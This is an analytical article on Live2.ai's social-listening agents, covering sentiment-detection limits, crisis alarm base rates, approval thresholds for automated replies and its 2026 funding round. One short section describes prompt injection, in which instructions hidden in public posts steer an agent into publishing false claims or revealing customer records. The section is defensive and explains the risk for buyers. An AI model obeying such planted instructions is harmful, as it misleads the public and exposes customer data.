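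Live2.ai describes the platform's two halves as a closed loop. The software uses public posts to choose what a brand should show shoppers, then uses the resulting clicks and sales to improve its next choice. However, a video at the top of a page gets extra clicks because of its position, and the software may wrongly count those clicks as evidence that it chose well.

### Four layers and eight agents

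The product has four layers. The bottom one, the data layer, gathers and stores posts, comments and reviews as they appear. VCCircle lists Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Reddit, X and review sites as the sources. Live2.ai says it built the system for a billion "events" a day. Its sample dashboard shows a brand with 18,200 mentions an hour, or about 437,000 a day. Nearly 2,300 brands that busy would be needed to produce a billion mentions a day, and Koora counted 245 customers in June 2026. The billion is therefore probably a design capacity, unless an "event" is something much smaller than a post, such as one view of a video.

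The layer above the data is a graph, a database of things and the links between them. Live2.ai's graph covers brands, creators, posts, audiences, conversations and campaigns. If a creator films herself with sunscreen from Chandni, the invented cosmetics brand, the software might link the video to her, the product and the campaign that paid for it. Staff could then ask which paid creators had mentioned the sunscreen's white cast, and the software would follow the links instead of searching every post for likely words.

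A wrong link can do a lot of damage because all eight agents use the same graph. If the software links complaints about a rival's sunscreen to Chandni, the crisis and reputation agents will both report trouble. Their agreement would look like confirmation even though both reports came from the same wrong link.

The third layer holds the AI models, some for text, others for pictures and sound, and others for forecasting. The top layer uses their results to send alerts and reports, publish shoppable posts and reply to the public.

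The agents are called Social Analyst, Crisis Detection, Brand Reputation, Trend Scout, Campaign Auditor, Influencer Intel, Executive Insights and Autonomous Response. Live2.ai says little about them beyond their names, so a buyer has to guess how Crisis Detection differs from Brand Reputation. They could be eight separate programs or one language model with eight sets of instructions.

Every agent runs the same loop, in which it takes signals from the graph, plans several steps, and produces a recommendation or a draft action. The software then checks the draft against the brand's rules, which can limit what an agent may do for each member of staff and require a person's approval above set thresholds. The software also records what the agent did so that staff can replay it.

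Live2.ai puts the human stage last, after "Actions", and describes it as "Review · approve · override · retrain". A person can approve a reply only before the software posts it, but retraining happens afterwards, so the order of the stages doesn't show whether a person reviews replies before they are posted. That presumably depends on how each brand sets its thresholds.

### An invented trend, from first posts to product page

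The home page outlines how a brand would respond to a trend. A signal emerges, someone or something validates it, the software generates a brief, the creative work is approved, and the brand goes to market. The company doesn't name the people responsible. At Chandni, the process might go like this.

On Monday, 40 people post videos of themselves going to work in tinted sunscreen and no foundation, under the tag "one-tube face". By Wednesday there are 180 such posts. Trend Scout compares that growth with other beauty tags and flags the tag. Nobody at Chandni has decided anything yet, but the analyst who set the growth threshold for flagging is responsible for what the others now see.

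The social media manager has to decide whether the trend is real. She checks the accounts and posting times, and finds that creators working for a rival posted 60 of the 180 videos within the same two hours. That leaves 120, still three times Monday's number. She accepts the trend and adds a note to leave out the shade that turns white on darker skin.

An agent then drafts a one-page brief from the posts, Chandni's catalogue and past sales. It suggests two videos and the headline "All-day protection, no foundation". The brand manager decides the page is worth the money. The colleague who checks product claims strikes out "all-day" because people have to reapply sunscreen.

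According to *Request Rights*, a page of Live2.ai's user guide, a member of staff next clicks a button under the chosen post and writes a request for rights, which the software publishes as a comment. If the creator agrees, the post moves from the "Curated Media" tab to "Approved Media". Chandni gets a reply from one of the two creators within an hour and never hears from the other.

On Friday afternoon the web manager checks which shades are in stock, tags them in the one approved video and publishes the page. Clicks and orders go back into the graph, and two weeks later the manager uses them to decide whether to keep the page up.

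An agent could cut the spotting and drafting from days to minutes, but it can do very little about a creator who doesn't read her comments. Venkat told VCCircle that brands are "drowning in signals and starved of action" and make most of their decisions too late. He may well be right, but more software won't remove the half of the delay in this example that comes from people outside the company.

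### What Live2.ai has shown so far

Public evidence for the older products is much better than for the agents. In July 2026 Live2.ai's *Help Center* listed more than a hundred pages on uploading videos, tagging products, building social walls, requesting rights, streaming live and adding team members. The list had no entry for social listening, crisis detection, automated replies or any of the eight agents. *Updating Roles*, the closest page to a permissions guide, explains how to change a colleague's role from a dropdown menu but doesn't mention approval thresholds.

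The company may give large customers a private manual, and it may have written more since July. But in its October announcement, Live2.ai said it would spend part of the new money to speed up development of its "agentic intelligence layer", VCCircle reported, which suggests the work is unfinished. The product could already work and need improvement, or it could barely exist outside demonstrations.

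Customers' accounts offer little evidence of how the platform reads social media and acts on it. The 13 reviews on Shopify are about shoppable video, and the newest one shown in AppNavigator's *Live2.ai ‑ Shoppable Videos for Shopify* is from November 2024. Live2.ai's *Creative Shoppable Video Ideas to Boost Your Video Shopping Strategy* names one success, the handbag brand Miraggio, which also used video.

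Another of the company's articles, *Case Studies*, credits its software with a 40 per cent rise in click-through at an unnamed footwear brand but gives no method or comparison. The article is unreliable because it describes a home-goods retailer as having a dull website, then a few lines later as having a physical shop with rearranged displays, and it has gaps where the supplier's name should be. There appears to be no public test of the agents and no customer account of using them.

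Some rivals have published a little more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes how the crayon maker Crayola used Emplifi's software to spot trends 90 per cent faster than with its old method, which could take days. The story comes from Emplifi's own marketing, but it names the customer and an employee whom a prospective buyer could contact.

The dashboards on the home page are illustrations. One shows a "predicted breakout in 48h" with 93 per cent confidence, above a button-like line that reads "act now". The top tag in its list is "#cleangirl", which refers to a look that was already widespread on TikTok in 2022. Another shows 41 per cent of shoppers reaching the checkout after a chat with the software, and a third shows a brand with a "trust score" of 96. Live2.ai doesn't say that it measured any of these figures at a real customer, so they can't be treated as test results.

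Pulsar's *How AI actually works in social listening* warns that two suppliers can describe themselves in almost the same words, and that a buyer may discover eighteen months later that a vital feature, such as an audit trail back to the evidence, was never there. Pulsar sells a competing product, so it has reason to encourage such doubts. Still, Live2.ai promises an audit trail, and a buyer could check it in ten minutes by picking a number on the dashboard and asking to see the posts behind it.

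### Tone and sarcasm in many languages

Live2.ai advertises coverage of more than 80 "market languages", which may only mean that its software accepts posts in those languages. Researchers have tested how well AI models judge such posts, but mostly with models far weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

A common measure in this research is the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Precision is the share of posts the program puts in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of posts belonging there that it finds. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) cites results by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, reached an F1 of about 84 per cent on sentiment in English and about 67 per cent in languages with little training text.

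An average over all posts can hide that kind of gap. Suppose nine in ten posts about Chandni are in English, where the software is right 95 per cent of the time, and the rest are in Bengali, where it is right 65 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 92 per cent, a figure that would mislead the manager for West Bengal. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* also reports earlier work in which large models performed differently on Bengali dialects, especially those associated with different religions.

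Sarcasm is harder to detect than plain sentiment. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested four language models on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English in which many Indians post. Half the test posts were sarcastic, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Without examples to learn from, the best model, Microsoft's Phi 4, scored 60.36 per cent, and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 49.53 per cent.

When the researchers gave the models a few worked examples, Llama moved from last place to first and beat Phi 4 by two percentage points. A ranking that changes so easily is a poor guide to which model a supplier should use. The researchers also tested DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained only on English sarcasm, and the paper's title suggests that it won.

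*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, a 2025 survey, describes a benchmark on which models trained on English from countries where most people speak it as a first language did worse on English from countries such as India. The drop was largest for sarcasm. The survey adds that larger models don't necessarily interpret a speaker's meaning correctly when it depends on culture or context.

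Many of the posts Live2.ai handles are videos, where the sarcasm may be in the voice. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared text, sound and pictures in English and Chinese clips. Sound was the most useful of the three on its own. Adding the others helped on some data but also introduced new errors, whereas the survey reports a benchmark on which combinations consistently did better. Software that reads only a transcript of a creator saying "lovely, so natural" misses the best clue, but software that analyses the whole video may still get it wrong.

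A South African result is more encouraging. *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025) analysed social media posts in English, Sepedi and Setswana and got the error rate below 1 per cent by combining the outputs of several models. The task may have been easier than detecting sarcasm in Hinglish, since most people who post about a broken water supply probably mean what they write. Even so, the result shows that sentiment analysis can work in a language with relatively little training text.

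Current models would very likely do better on all these tests, but Live2.ai may not be able to afford to use them on every post. A brand as busy as the one on its sample dashboard would receive about 13 million mentions a month. If a strong model cost a tenth of a US cent per post, reading them all would cost about $13,000 a month, while Live2.ai's average customer pays about $1,400. A supplier in that position would send most posts to a small, cheap model and use the strong one only for doubtful cases, so the weaknesses of small models still matter.

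Chandni can tolerate some errors if they stay constant. In the sunscreen's launch week, 60 per cent of posts were favourable and 25 per cent critical, a net sentiment of +35. If the software mistakes a fifth of the critical posts for praise, it will report 65 and 20, or +45. If it makes the same mistake every week, a ten-point fall in net sentiment would still appear as a fall of six to ten points, six if the cause was more criticism and ten if it was less praise. Comparisons between languages are much less reliable. If the software misses more sarcasm in Hindi than in English, the sunscreen will seem more popular among Hindi speakers than it is. The South African study recommends looking at each language and topic separately, which helps staff find such differences but doesn't show whether the customers or the software caused them.

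### 2,093 alarms

A crisis detector has another problem, because crises are rare. Suppose 100,000 posts mention Chandni and 100 of them concern a real crisis, a batch of sunscreen that causes burns. The detector catches 95 per cent of those 100 posts and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the rest.

It finds 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 99,900 posts, which is 1,998. Staff receive 2,093 alarms, of which 95, or about one in 22, are real. Reading them all at half a minute each would take more than 17 hours.

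In a test with 100 crisis posts and 100 ordinary ones, the same detector would catch 95 of the crisis posts and raise two false alarms, for an F1 score of 96 per cent. On Chandni's 100,000 posts, its F1 score is under 9 per cent, only because crisis posts make up a much smaller share of the total. A buyer who hears that a detector is "95 per cent accurate" should therefore ask how many false alarms it would raise in a normal week.

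Chandni would benefit more from fewer false alarms than from catching the last five posts. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of posts instead of 2 per cent, it would raise about 195 alarms, and roughly half would be real. This usually means requiring stronger evidence before flagging a post, so the detector would also miss more of the real ones.

A better approach is to watch the rate of alarms. The 1,998 false alarms average about 12 an hour over a week. If the 95 real ones arrive within three hours, the rate rises to more than 40 an hour. Chandni could ignore single alarms and wake somebody only when there are 30 in an hour, which would rarely happen by chance. Emplifi says its software similarly uses how fast sentiment changes and how far it spreads across platforms to distinguish a crisis from a post that has merely gone viral.

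This works for sudden trouble but not for slow trouble. If the burns were reported over a week, they would add about one alarm every two hours, and nobody would notice. False alarms can also arrive together. If a comedian jokes that the sunscreen has ruined his life and 500 fans repeat the line, the detector may mistake every copy for a real complaint.

For complaints about injuries, Chandni would do better with a crude rule that sends any post containing "burn", "rash" or "hospital" to a person, however few such posts there are. The rule needs a version for each language and will also flag many posts from tourists with sunburn. But missing a real injury is so much worse than reading an irrelevant post that I expect most cosmetics companies would accept the rule.

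### Forecasting trends and finding fakes

The 93 per cent on Live2.ai's trend graphic can't be checked against published results. If Trend Scout gave 100 trends a 93 per cent chance of breaking out within 48 hours, about 93 of them should do so. Live2.ai doesn't publish a record of how many do, and it doesn't define a breakout. The same forecasts could look excellent if a breakout meant a doubling in posts, which is common among tags that are already growing, or terrible if it meant a million views, which is uncommon.

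A forecast's timing matters as much as its accuracy. A post's spread is easier to predict once it has started, but by then a brand has less time to use the forecast. How far a post spreads also depends on the social networks' ranking systems, which an outside supplier can't see and the networks can change overnight.

A weak forecast can still be useful if acting on it is cheap. Suppose a product page costs Chandni Rs 20,000 to make and brings in Rs 1 lakh of profit if the trend takes off. If the forecast is right only 30 per cent of the time, the page brings in Rs 30,000 on average, so it is a reasonable bet. Ordering another 50,000 tubes on the same evidence would be reckless. Chandni could test Trend Scout by writing down every forecast for three months, before the outcome is known, and then counting how many were right.

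Fake accounts and reviews make all of this harder, because they can create a trend or crisis that involves no customers. Research on fake news shows how a detector can seem better than it is. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes a widely used collection of genuine Reuters articles and articles from known misinformation sites. A program could score well on it by recognising Reuters's house style, without judging whether the articles are true. The paper also cites work by Silva and colleagues in which detectors trained on one kind of English news often failed on another.

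Detecting fake reviews is a different task, but it has the same problem. A program trained on one seller's fake reviews may learn that seller's habits and miss fakes written by other sellers.

Live2.ai's trust graphic shows 1.8 million bot and spam items filtered and 99.2 per cent authenticity. Neither number measures how many real people's posts the filter removed. Suppose Chandni has 100,000 reviews, 5,000 of them fake, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly removes 1 per cent of the genuine reviews. It would delete 5,450 reviews, including 950 from real customers. Chandni could then truthfully advertise that 99.5 per cent of its remaining reviews are genuine. But if short, angry reviews look more like spam than long, happy ones, many of the 950 will be complaints.

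The same graphic lists 100 per cent of posts as complying with disclosure rules. Software can check whether a creator whom Chandni paid has labelled her post as advertising. It usually can't detect that a retailer or an agency paid somebody else without telling Chandni.

### Replying in the brand's name

Autonomous Response can embarrass a customer more than any other agent, because the public sees its wrong replies and can keep screenshots of them after they are deleted. A mistake by Trend Scout wastes an afternoon of Chandni's time.

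Some of an agent's errors do far more harm than others. Thanking somebody twice does none. Promising a refund that Chandni doesn't offer may cost the company the price of one tube, or of thousands if other customers see the promise. Assuring a woman with a rash that the product is safe could contribute to an injury. At 1,000 replies a week and an error rate of 2 per cent, Chandni would publish 20 wrong answers a week, and the damage would depend almost entirely on what kinds of errors they were.

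Approval thresholds are meant to deal with this. Chandni might let the agent answer questions about shades and shop hours by itself, but require a person's approval for anything about health, money or the law, and for any reply to an account with a large following. Live2.ai lists approval thresholds among its controls, along with "kill switches" that stop an agent, but it doesn't publish the default settings.

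Such a threshold is weak because the software often has to understand a post to know which rule applies. *How to set up and use Social Engagement agent*, a guide from the rival company Birdeye, gives an example in which the agent classes a message as appreciative, positive and of low urgency, then drafts a short, warm reply with an emoji. That reply suits real appreciation, but if the message had been "great, now I look like a ghost", a single misreading could have produced both the same cheerful reply and the low urgency rating that let it skip review.

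Chandni can reduce that risk with rules that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as holding every reply to a post that contains the word "rash". Staff can also check a random sample of the replies that went out without approval. If they read 50 in a week and find one bad reply, the true rate is probably between almost zero and 10%, so they would need several weeks of samples before relaxing the rules.

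If 300 of the 1,000 weekly replies need approval and each takes a minute, review takes five hours a week. The long delays come when no reviewer is working. A complaint posted at 11 p.m. on Friday waits 58 hours for a reviewer who starts at 9 a.m. on Monday.

An average reply time can hide long waits for approval. Birdeye includes approval delays in the average it shows customers. If 700 replies go out after a minute and 300 wait six hours, the average is about an hour and fifty minutes, a wait that no customer experienced. Chandni should look at the two groups separately, especially since the slow group contains the people with rashes and refund claims.

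A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless drafts in a row may stop reading them properly. Reviewers could therefore catch more errors if they received fewer drafts, provided the software picks the ones most likely to contain errors.

Rivals differ in what they automate. BrandJet's *AI Agents overview* says drafts go to an approval queue by default, and a customer can switch to automatic posting "once you trust it". Emplifi divides the work by whether a mistake can be undone. In a crisis, its software automatically pauses scheduled advertising and alerts the team, but a person has to approve every public statement. This division seems good, because an advertisement that goes out a day late does little harm, while an apology for something the brand didn't do can itself become news.

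Live2.ai's outline of a crisis includes a step called "AI / human response", which does not specify who would write to the public. Venkat speaks of detection, decision and activation in "one governed loop". The speed of that loop will depend heavily on how often it has to wait for a person.

There is some evidence that a mixed system works, but not much. Emplifi reports that Freshpet, a pet-food company, gave routine questions to bots and sent emotional conversations about animals' health to staff. Calls fell by 40 per cent and staff response times improved by 29 per cent. These are the supplier's own figures, and they measure workload and speed. Calls could have fallen because the bots answered people's questions or because people gave up, and Emplifi gives no error rate that would help to tell which.

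### Posts written to mislead an agent

Anyone can write a public post, including people who want to manipulate the software that reads it. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text, and it doesn't always keep the two apart. Someone can therefore put instructions in a post, review or image, hoping the agent will treat them as an order from the brand.

The possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it only summarises posts, it may distort them. If it can publish replies, it might post something false under Chandni's name, and if it also has access to customer records, it might reveal them. It is safest to give an agent that reads public posts as few powers as possible and leave publishing to a separate step with its own checks.

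Live2.ai's permission check should help prevent actions that the brand never allows. It would help less with an allowed action that has bad content, such as an ordinary reply containing a false claim. A reviewer is more likely to catch the false claim if the screen shows the original post beside the draft. The company mentions audit trails and test suites but has not published how well its agents handle hostile posts.

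A rival or a prankster could set off the crisis detector by paying for two hundred plainly worded complaints about burns, even if the detector interpreted every word correctly. Somebody would still have to ring a few of the customers and check the sunscreen before Chandni apologised or withdrew a batch.

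## October 2026: the round, its investors and its arithmetic

Live2.ai plans to use some of the money it raised in October 2026 to finish the agents. IvyCap Ventures led the round, which totaled Rs 130 crore, or about $14 million. Part of that sum bought new shares from the company, and the rest bought existing shares from early-stage and angel investors. (Angels are individuals who invest their own money in young companies.) VCCircle reported that Live2.ai did not disclose the split.

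A lead investor usually negotiates the price and puts in the most money, and others join on the same terms. VCCircle named no other investors, so IvyCap may have supplied all of the Rs 130 crore or only a large part of it.

Of the money raised, the company can spend only the primary capital. Besides the agents, it wants to fund sales to large companies and global consumer brands, and regional cloud infrastructure in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. It also plans to hire in North America, Europe, Singapore and India, where it wants engineers, data scientists and "customer success" staff, who help subscribers use the software.

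### How much reached the company

If 30 per cent of the round was secondary, the sellers would have got Rs 39 crore and the company Rs 91 crore, about $9.8 million. If investors also valued the company at Rs 500 crore before the new money, it would have been worth Rs 591 crore afterwards, because it had another Rs 91 crore in the bank. If the buyers paid the same price for every share, old or new, their Rs 130 crore would have bought 130/591 of the company, or 22 per cent. A shareholder who had 10 per cent and sold nothing would now have 8.5 per cent.

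The 30 per cent and the Rs 500 crore are both invented. The table shows the effect of changing the secondary share while the value before the new money stays at Rs 500 crore. The last column assumes that Live2.ai hires 60 engineers in Bengaluru at Rs 40 lakh a year each and 20 people in North America at $150,000 a year each, and pays them only from the new money. Together they would cost about $5.6 million a year.

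| Secondary share | Company receives | Buyers' stake | Wages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Rs 117 crore ($12.6 million) | 21% | 27 months |
| 30% | Rs 91 crore ($9.8 million) | 22% | 21 months |
| 50% | Rs 65 crore ($7.0 million) | 23% | 15 months |
| 70% | Rs 39 crore ($4.2 million) | 24% | 9 months |

The buyers' stake hardly changes even though the company's cash changes threefold. If IvyCap published the size of its stake, outsiders still could not tell whether Live2.ai could fund its plans for two years or nine months.

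A high secondary share is quite possible. Koora, Xelpmoc's finance chief, had been describing the software business as "EBITDA positive" since June 2025. If that is right, the company may not have needed the round to survive and could have let much of the money go to early backers.

The buyers' stake depends more on the valuation. In November 2023 investors valued the company at about $21 million including their own money, which is just under Rs 200 crore at the October 2026 exchange rate. If IvyCap and any other buyers had invested at that valuation, with 30 per cent of the round secondary, they would now own about 45 per cent of the company. Venture investors seldom want that much at this stage, because the founders need a large enough stake to keep working for it, and later rounds will shrink that stake further. The valuation has therefore very probably risen well above its 2023 level.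 At Rs 350 crore before the new money the buyers would hold 29 per cent, and at Rs 1,000 crore they would hold 12 per cent. The true valuation is likely to be between those two figures. Rs 350 crore is about nine times the annual recurring revenue (ARR) Koora gave in June 2026, and Rs 1,000 crore is about 26 times.

Public records can settle some questions about the round. When an Indian company issues shares, it has to file Form PAS-3 with the Registrar of Companies, giving the number of shares and their price. Multiplying the two gives the primary capital, and multiplying the price by all the company's shares gives a valuation. Sales between shareholders don't go on that form, but they change the list of shareholders that the company files each year.

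### One price for old and new shares?

New investors in a startup usually get preference shares, while angels and founders often hold ordinary ones. If the company is sold for a low price, the holders of preference shares get their money back first. In the same invented case, if somebody bought all of Live2.ai for Rs 91 crore, the holders of the new shares could take the full amount and leave an angel with nothing. Someone buying the angel's shares might therefore insist on paying less for them.

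In practice, most buyers pay nearly as much for existing shares of a lower class as for new preference shares, or more. EY's *Empirical analysis of observed discounts in secondary transactions of new-age companies* compares the prices investors paid for the two at about the same time. In 260 deals, the existing shares sold at a discount of 5 per cent or less, or at a premium. In the other 46, the discount averaged 19 per cent, and in seven of those it exceeded 25 per cent.

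One of EY's explanations is that investors often expect a startup either to succeed hugely or to fail completely. The right to be paid first is worth something only between those extremes, because a complete failure leaves nothing to share out and after a huge success everyone does better by taking a percentage of the price.

A discount on Live2.ai's old shares would raise the buyers' stake only slightly. If the sellers had accepted 19 per cent less than the new price, Rs 39 crore would have bought shares worth Rs 48 crore at that price, and the buyers would hold 23.5 per cent instead of 22.

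### Why early investors sell

Two of Live2.ai's backers, SOSV and Duane Park, had invested by 2019, when the company was still a bucket-list site. A venture fund typically has about ten years to invest its money and return the proceeds. Houlihan Lokey's *India PE VC Exit Landscape* uses two ratios to describe Indian funds' progress in returning money. DPI is the cash a fund has paid out for each rupee its investors put in, and RVPI is the estimated value, per rupee put in, of what the fund still holds.

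A fund that took in Rs 100 crore, has paid out Rs 30 crore, and holds shares it values at Rs 120 crore has a DPI of 0.3 and an RVPI of 1.2. If it sells Rs 10 crore of those shares at their recorded value and passes on the cash, the ratios become 0.4 and 1.1. The total is still 1.5, but the fund's investors now have another Rs 10 crore in cash, which a later write-down cannot reduce. A fund manager who wants to raise another fund therefore has a good reason to sell shares even in a company that is doing well.

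There was no obvious better chance to sell. In the transcript Xelpmoc (2025) filed that November, a shareholder asked whether Woovly, as Koora still called the company, might go public by 2027 or 2028. Koora answered, "Woovly may be or may not be." He was more hopeful about another startup, Mihup.

The rise in the share price is another reason to sell. The investor who bought into the rights issue of early 2023 did so when the company was valued at about Rs 33 crore. If the October 2026 valuation was Rs 500 crore, and the company had issued no other shares since the end of 2023, those shares would have risen to 11 to 14 times their purchase price in under four years. An investor in that position might sell half because one startup had become too large a part of their savings.

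A sale is weak evidence that the seller has doubts about the company. Early shareholders often know things that outsiders don't, but the buyer here was a professional investor who had presumably examined the accounts. It would help to know whether the sellers kept any shares. VCCircle wrote that they "sold their stakes", which suggests they kept none, but a journalist could easily use the phrase for a partial sale too.

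It is also unclear whether any existing investor bought more shares. VCCircle named two that did in the 2019 round, SOSV and Xelpmoc, but it names none for 2026. Companies like to advertise such support, so the omission makes it slightly more likely that the existing investors sold or stayed out. Sony Innovation Fund probably still holds shares, since VCCircle's headline describes it as a backer of the company.

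### Whether Xelpmoc was among the sellers

Xelpmoc is an obvious candidate because it has held its stake since 2019 and is losing money. It owned 8.96 per cent in March 2023, which the November 2023 round would have reduced to about 8.4 per cent. At the hypothetical valuation of Rs 500 crore, that stake would be worth Rs 42 crore. Screener's *Xelpmoc Design and Tech Ltd* puts Xelpmoc's entire stock-market value at Rs 111 crore.

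There is no good evidence that Xelpmoc sold shares in the round. Xelpmoc (2026) recorded just under Rs 10 crore from selling investments in the year to March 2026, but that was months before the round. The money almost certainly came from the sale of part of its stake in Mihup, to which Iyer attributed Rs 10 crore in *Xelpmoc Q4 FY26 Revenue Jumps 52.8% to ₹1.08 Crore*.

Xelpmoc's investments fell from Rs 78.3 crore in March 2026 to Rs 69.5 crore in September, according to Screener. It is more likely that Xelpmoc spent some of its savings and lowered its valuation of some startups than that it sold shares. It was losing about Rs 2 crore a quarter, and its total assets fell by Rs 7.9 crore. Selling shares at about their recorded value would have left total assets roughly level, because Xelpmoc would have had cash or fund units in place of the shares.

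The September figures also predate the announcement, so they would not include a sale that closed in October. Screener's one-line summary of Xelpmoc's November 2026 call gives revenue of Rs 8.6 million and a net loss of Rs 22.1 million and mentions no sale. A payment near Rs 42 crore would have been by far the biggest news of the quarter, so Xelpmoc probably didn't sell its whole stake, though it may have sold a small part. The accounts for the year to March 2027 will have to include the cash from any sale.

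### Did revenue grow fourfold?

The round was accompanied by claims that revenue had grown fourfold in 12 months and that 90 per cent of it came from outside India. VCCircle's report includes neither claim.

Live2.ai almost certainly earns less than $9.6 million a year, the figure obtained by multiplying by four the ARR of $2.4 million that Koora gave in June 2025. Koora's figure for June 2026, in the transcript on FinancialReports, was $4.1 million, or 1.7 times the figure of a year earlier. To reach $9.6 million by late October, ARR would have had to grow by 19 per cent a month, after growing by less than 5 per cent a month in the year to June.

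The multiplication also uses ARR in place of revenue and starts from June, but the 12 months before the announcement began in October 2025. ARR was about $3 million by then, and four times that would be $12 million, which is even less believable.

The claim could still be true in some form, because a young business's revenue can grow much faster than its ARR. Suppose a supplier's ARR rises steadily from zero to $2 million in its first year and to $4 million in its second. Its revenue each year equals its average ARR, which is $1 million in the first year and $3 million in the second, so revenue triples while ARR only doubles. If the supplier had sold nothing for the first six months and then climbed steadily to $2 million in the next six, it would have earned only $500,000 in the first year, and revenue would have grown sixfold.

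Live2.ai launched its software in February 2024, so its first full financial year ended in March 2025. Fourfold growth from that year to the next is quite plausible.

Fourfold growth in the 12 months up to the announcement is much harder to believe. Going by the ARR figures that Xelpmoc and Koora gave, the software earned about $1.05 million between early June and late October 2025. Fourfold growth would therefore require more than $4.2 million, because the company also earned money in the seven months before June. If ARR kept growing after June 2026 as it had over the previous half-year, revenue for the 12 months to October 2026 was about $3.9 million. So either sales jumped in the summer, or the claim covers a different period or only part of the business, such as contracts with large companies.

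Woovly India's accounts for the year to March 2026 would help decide between these. Indian companies normally have to file their accounts by about the end of October, so they should be available soon if they aren't already. Until then, an ARR of $4 million to $5 million is a better guess for October 2026 than $9.6 million.

### Customers abroad, and fewer of them

If 90 per cent of the income comes from abroad, foreign customers account for about $3.7 million of the June 2026 ARR and Indian ones for about $400,000. Small Indian shops can make up much of the customer list while contributing very little of the income, so this split is compatible with the company's displayed Shopify reviews all coming from India. If 100 of the 245 brands were Indian, for example, they would pay an average of about $4,100 a year each, and the other 145 would pay about $25,000.

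"Outside India" may also refer to where customers are billed rather than where they use the software. A multinational might pay from Singapore for a tool its Mumbai office uses. Live2.ai hasn't said which it means.

When the rupee falls, revenue from customers who pay in dollars grows slightly faster in rupees. A $10,000 contract brings in Rs 8.6 lakh at 86 rupees to the dollar and Rs 9.3 lakh at 93, a rise of 8 per cent with no new business. If the fourfold figure is in rupees, the exchange rate accounts for very little of it.

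The number of brands, however, seems to have fallen. Koora gave 280 in June 2025 and 245 on the next two calls, and VCCircle reported "more than 200" in October 2026. That phrase is consistent with 245 and even 280, so the number may not have fallen further. But a company with 280 customers would normally write "more than 250" in a press statement, so the number probably did fall below 250.

VCCircle placed the 200 brands in the US, Europe and Southeast Asia, leaving out India. Live2.ai may have counted only its foreign customers, in which case the total could be well above 200 and might even have grown. Titan, one of the four customers VCCircle named, weakens this explanation because it is an Indian group, though it also sells abroad.

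A customer count can also change when the definition of a customer changes. L'Oréal is one customer if the company counts contracts, and several if it counts each L'Oréal label that uses the software. A supplier that moves from small shops to multinationals has to choose between the two, and the choice can change the total more than a year of sales does.

If ARR was still $4.1 million and the number of brands had fallen to 200, the average brand would pay about $20,500 a year, which would fit the plan to sell to large companies.

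### IvyCap and what it needs from the deal

IvyCap Ventures is an early-stage investor that closed its third fund at Rs 2,100 crore in June 2024. The firm hasn't said which fund bought the Live2.ai shares, but the third is the most likely. If that fund supplied the whole Rs 130 crore, the investment took about 6 per cent of its capital.

Live2.ai's Rs 130 crore round was larger than two of IvyCap Ventures' other recent deals combined, though part of the money went to selling shareholders. In October 2025 IvyCap led a round of about Rs 20 crore in FlexifyMe, a physiotherapy startup, according to DealStreetAsia's *IvyCap Ventures leads funding in FlexifyMe and other India deals*. In January 2026 it led a Rs 58 crore round in Spector.ai.

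Spector.ai has much in common with Live2.ai. It builds AI agents that look for signs of impending machine failure in refineries, chemical plants and factories and suggest what to do, according to Entrepreneur India's *Spector.ai Raises INR 58 Cr Funding Led by IvyCap Ventures* (2026). Both companies store what they know in a graph that their agents use, employ engineers in India and sell to large companies abroad, so IvyCap appears to be backing the same idea in two industries. The idea is easier to test in Spector.ai's industry, because an engineer can take apart a pump that an agent has flagged or see whether it breaks down, while a brand has nothing to inspect to find out whether its "trust score" should have been 96.

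Venkat praised IvyCap's "track record of building category leaders out of India", but he had just taken its money, so his praise is not independent evidence. A better test of a venture firm is the cash it has returned to its own investors, which the DPI ratio above measures.

Most startups fail or return little, so venture investors look for companies that could each repay a whole fund. If IvyCap holds 22 per cent and never sells or gets diluted, Live2.ai would have to be worth about Rs 9,500 crore, just over $1 billion, for the stake to match the fund's Rs 2,100 crore. That is 16 times the invented valuation of Rs 591 crore. At the same multiple of ARR, Live2.ai would need ARR of about $66 million.

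IvyCap can do well with much less. If Live2.ai tripled its ARR to about $12 million and kept the same multiple, the stake would triple in value. But a fund has incentives to pursue the larger goal, so Live2.ai will probably spend the primary capital quickly instead of staying small and profitable.

### Other Indian AI rounds of 2026

Live2.ai raised its money in a year when investors seemed to favour companies that had survived difficult years. According to Xelpmoc, its chief executive, Sandipan Chattopadhyay, told shareholders in November 2025 that "survivors who held on" were getting more funding while new startups still faced serious difficulty. Live2.ai fits the description of a survivor well, since it failed to attract new investors at the start of 2023 and had to change its business a year later.

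Live2.ai's round was mid-sized for the year. Equal AI, the call-assistant company, raised about twice as much in June, VCCircle reported. The closest round in size was that of Matters.AI, which sells software that protects companies' data and raised Rs 115 crore in November, according to VCCircle's *Data security startup Matters.AI, silver jeweller Zavya, Ionic Wealth bag funding* (2026).

| Company | Month of 2026 | Product | Amount | Label |
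|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spector.ai | January | Agents for industrial plants | Rs 58 crore ($6.7 million) | None given |
| Equal AI | June | Call assistant | Rs 286 crore ($30 million) | Series B |
| Live2.ai | October | Social listening and shoppable content | Rs 130 crore ($14 million) | Pre-Series B |
| Matters.AI | November | Data security | Rs 115 crore ($12.4 million) | None given |

The ranking by size is uncertain because Live2.ai's figure includes money paid to selling shareholders rather than to the company. Assuming the other rounds were entirely primary, Live2.ai received more than Matters.AI only if less than 12 per cent of its round was secondary. If the secondary share was 30 per cent, Live2.ai received Rs 24 crore less than Matters.AI. It received more than Spector.ai unless that share exceeded 55 per cent.

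## After the round: data access, law and competitors

The new money can pay for salespeople abroad and regional servers, but Live2.ai also needs the social networks to let it read and reuse posts. The company doesn't say whether it has contracts with them, buys posts from data brokers or collects them some other way, so the networks' standard terms show only the rules that would apply without a special deal. Foreign rules already matter to Live2.ai, which says about 90 per cent of its revenue comes from outside India, according to TrustList's *Live2.ai raises Rs 130 crore to sell AI social agents*.

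### X: half a cent a post

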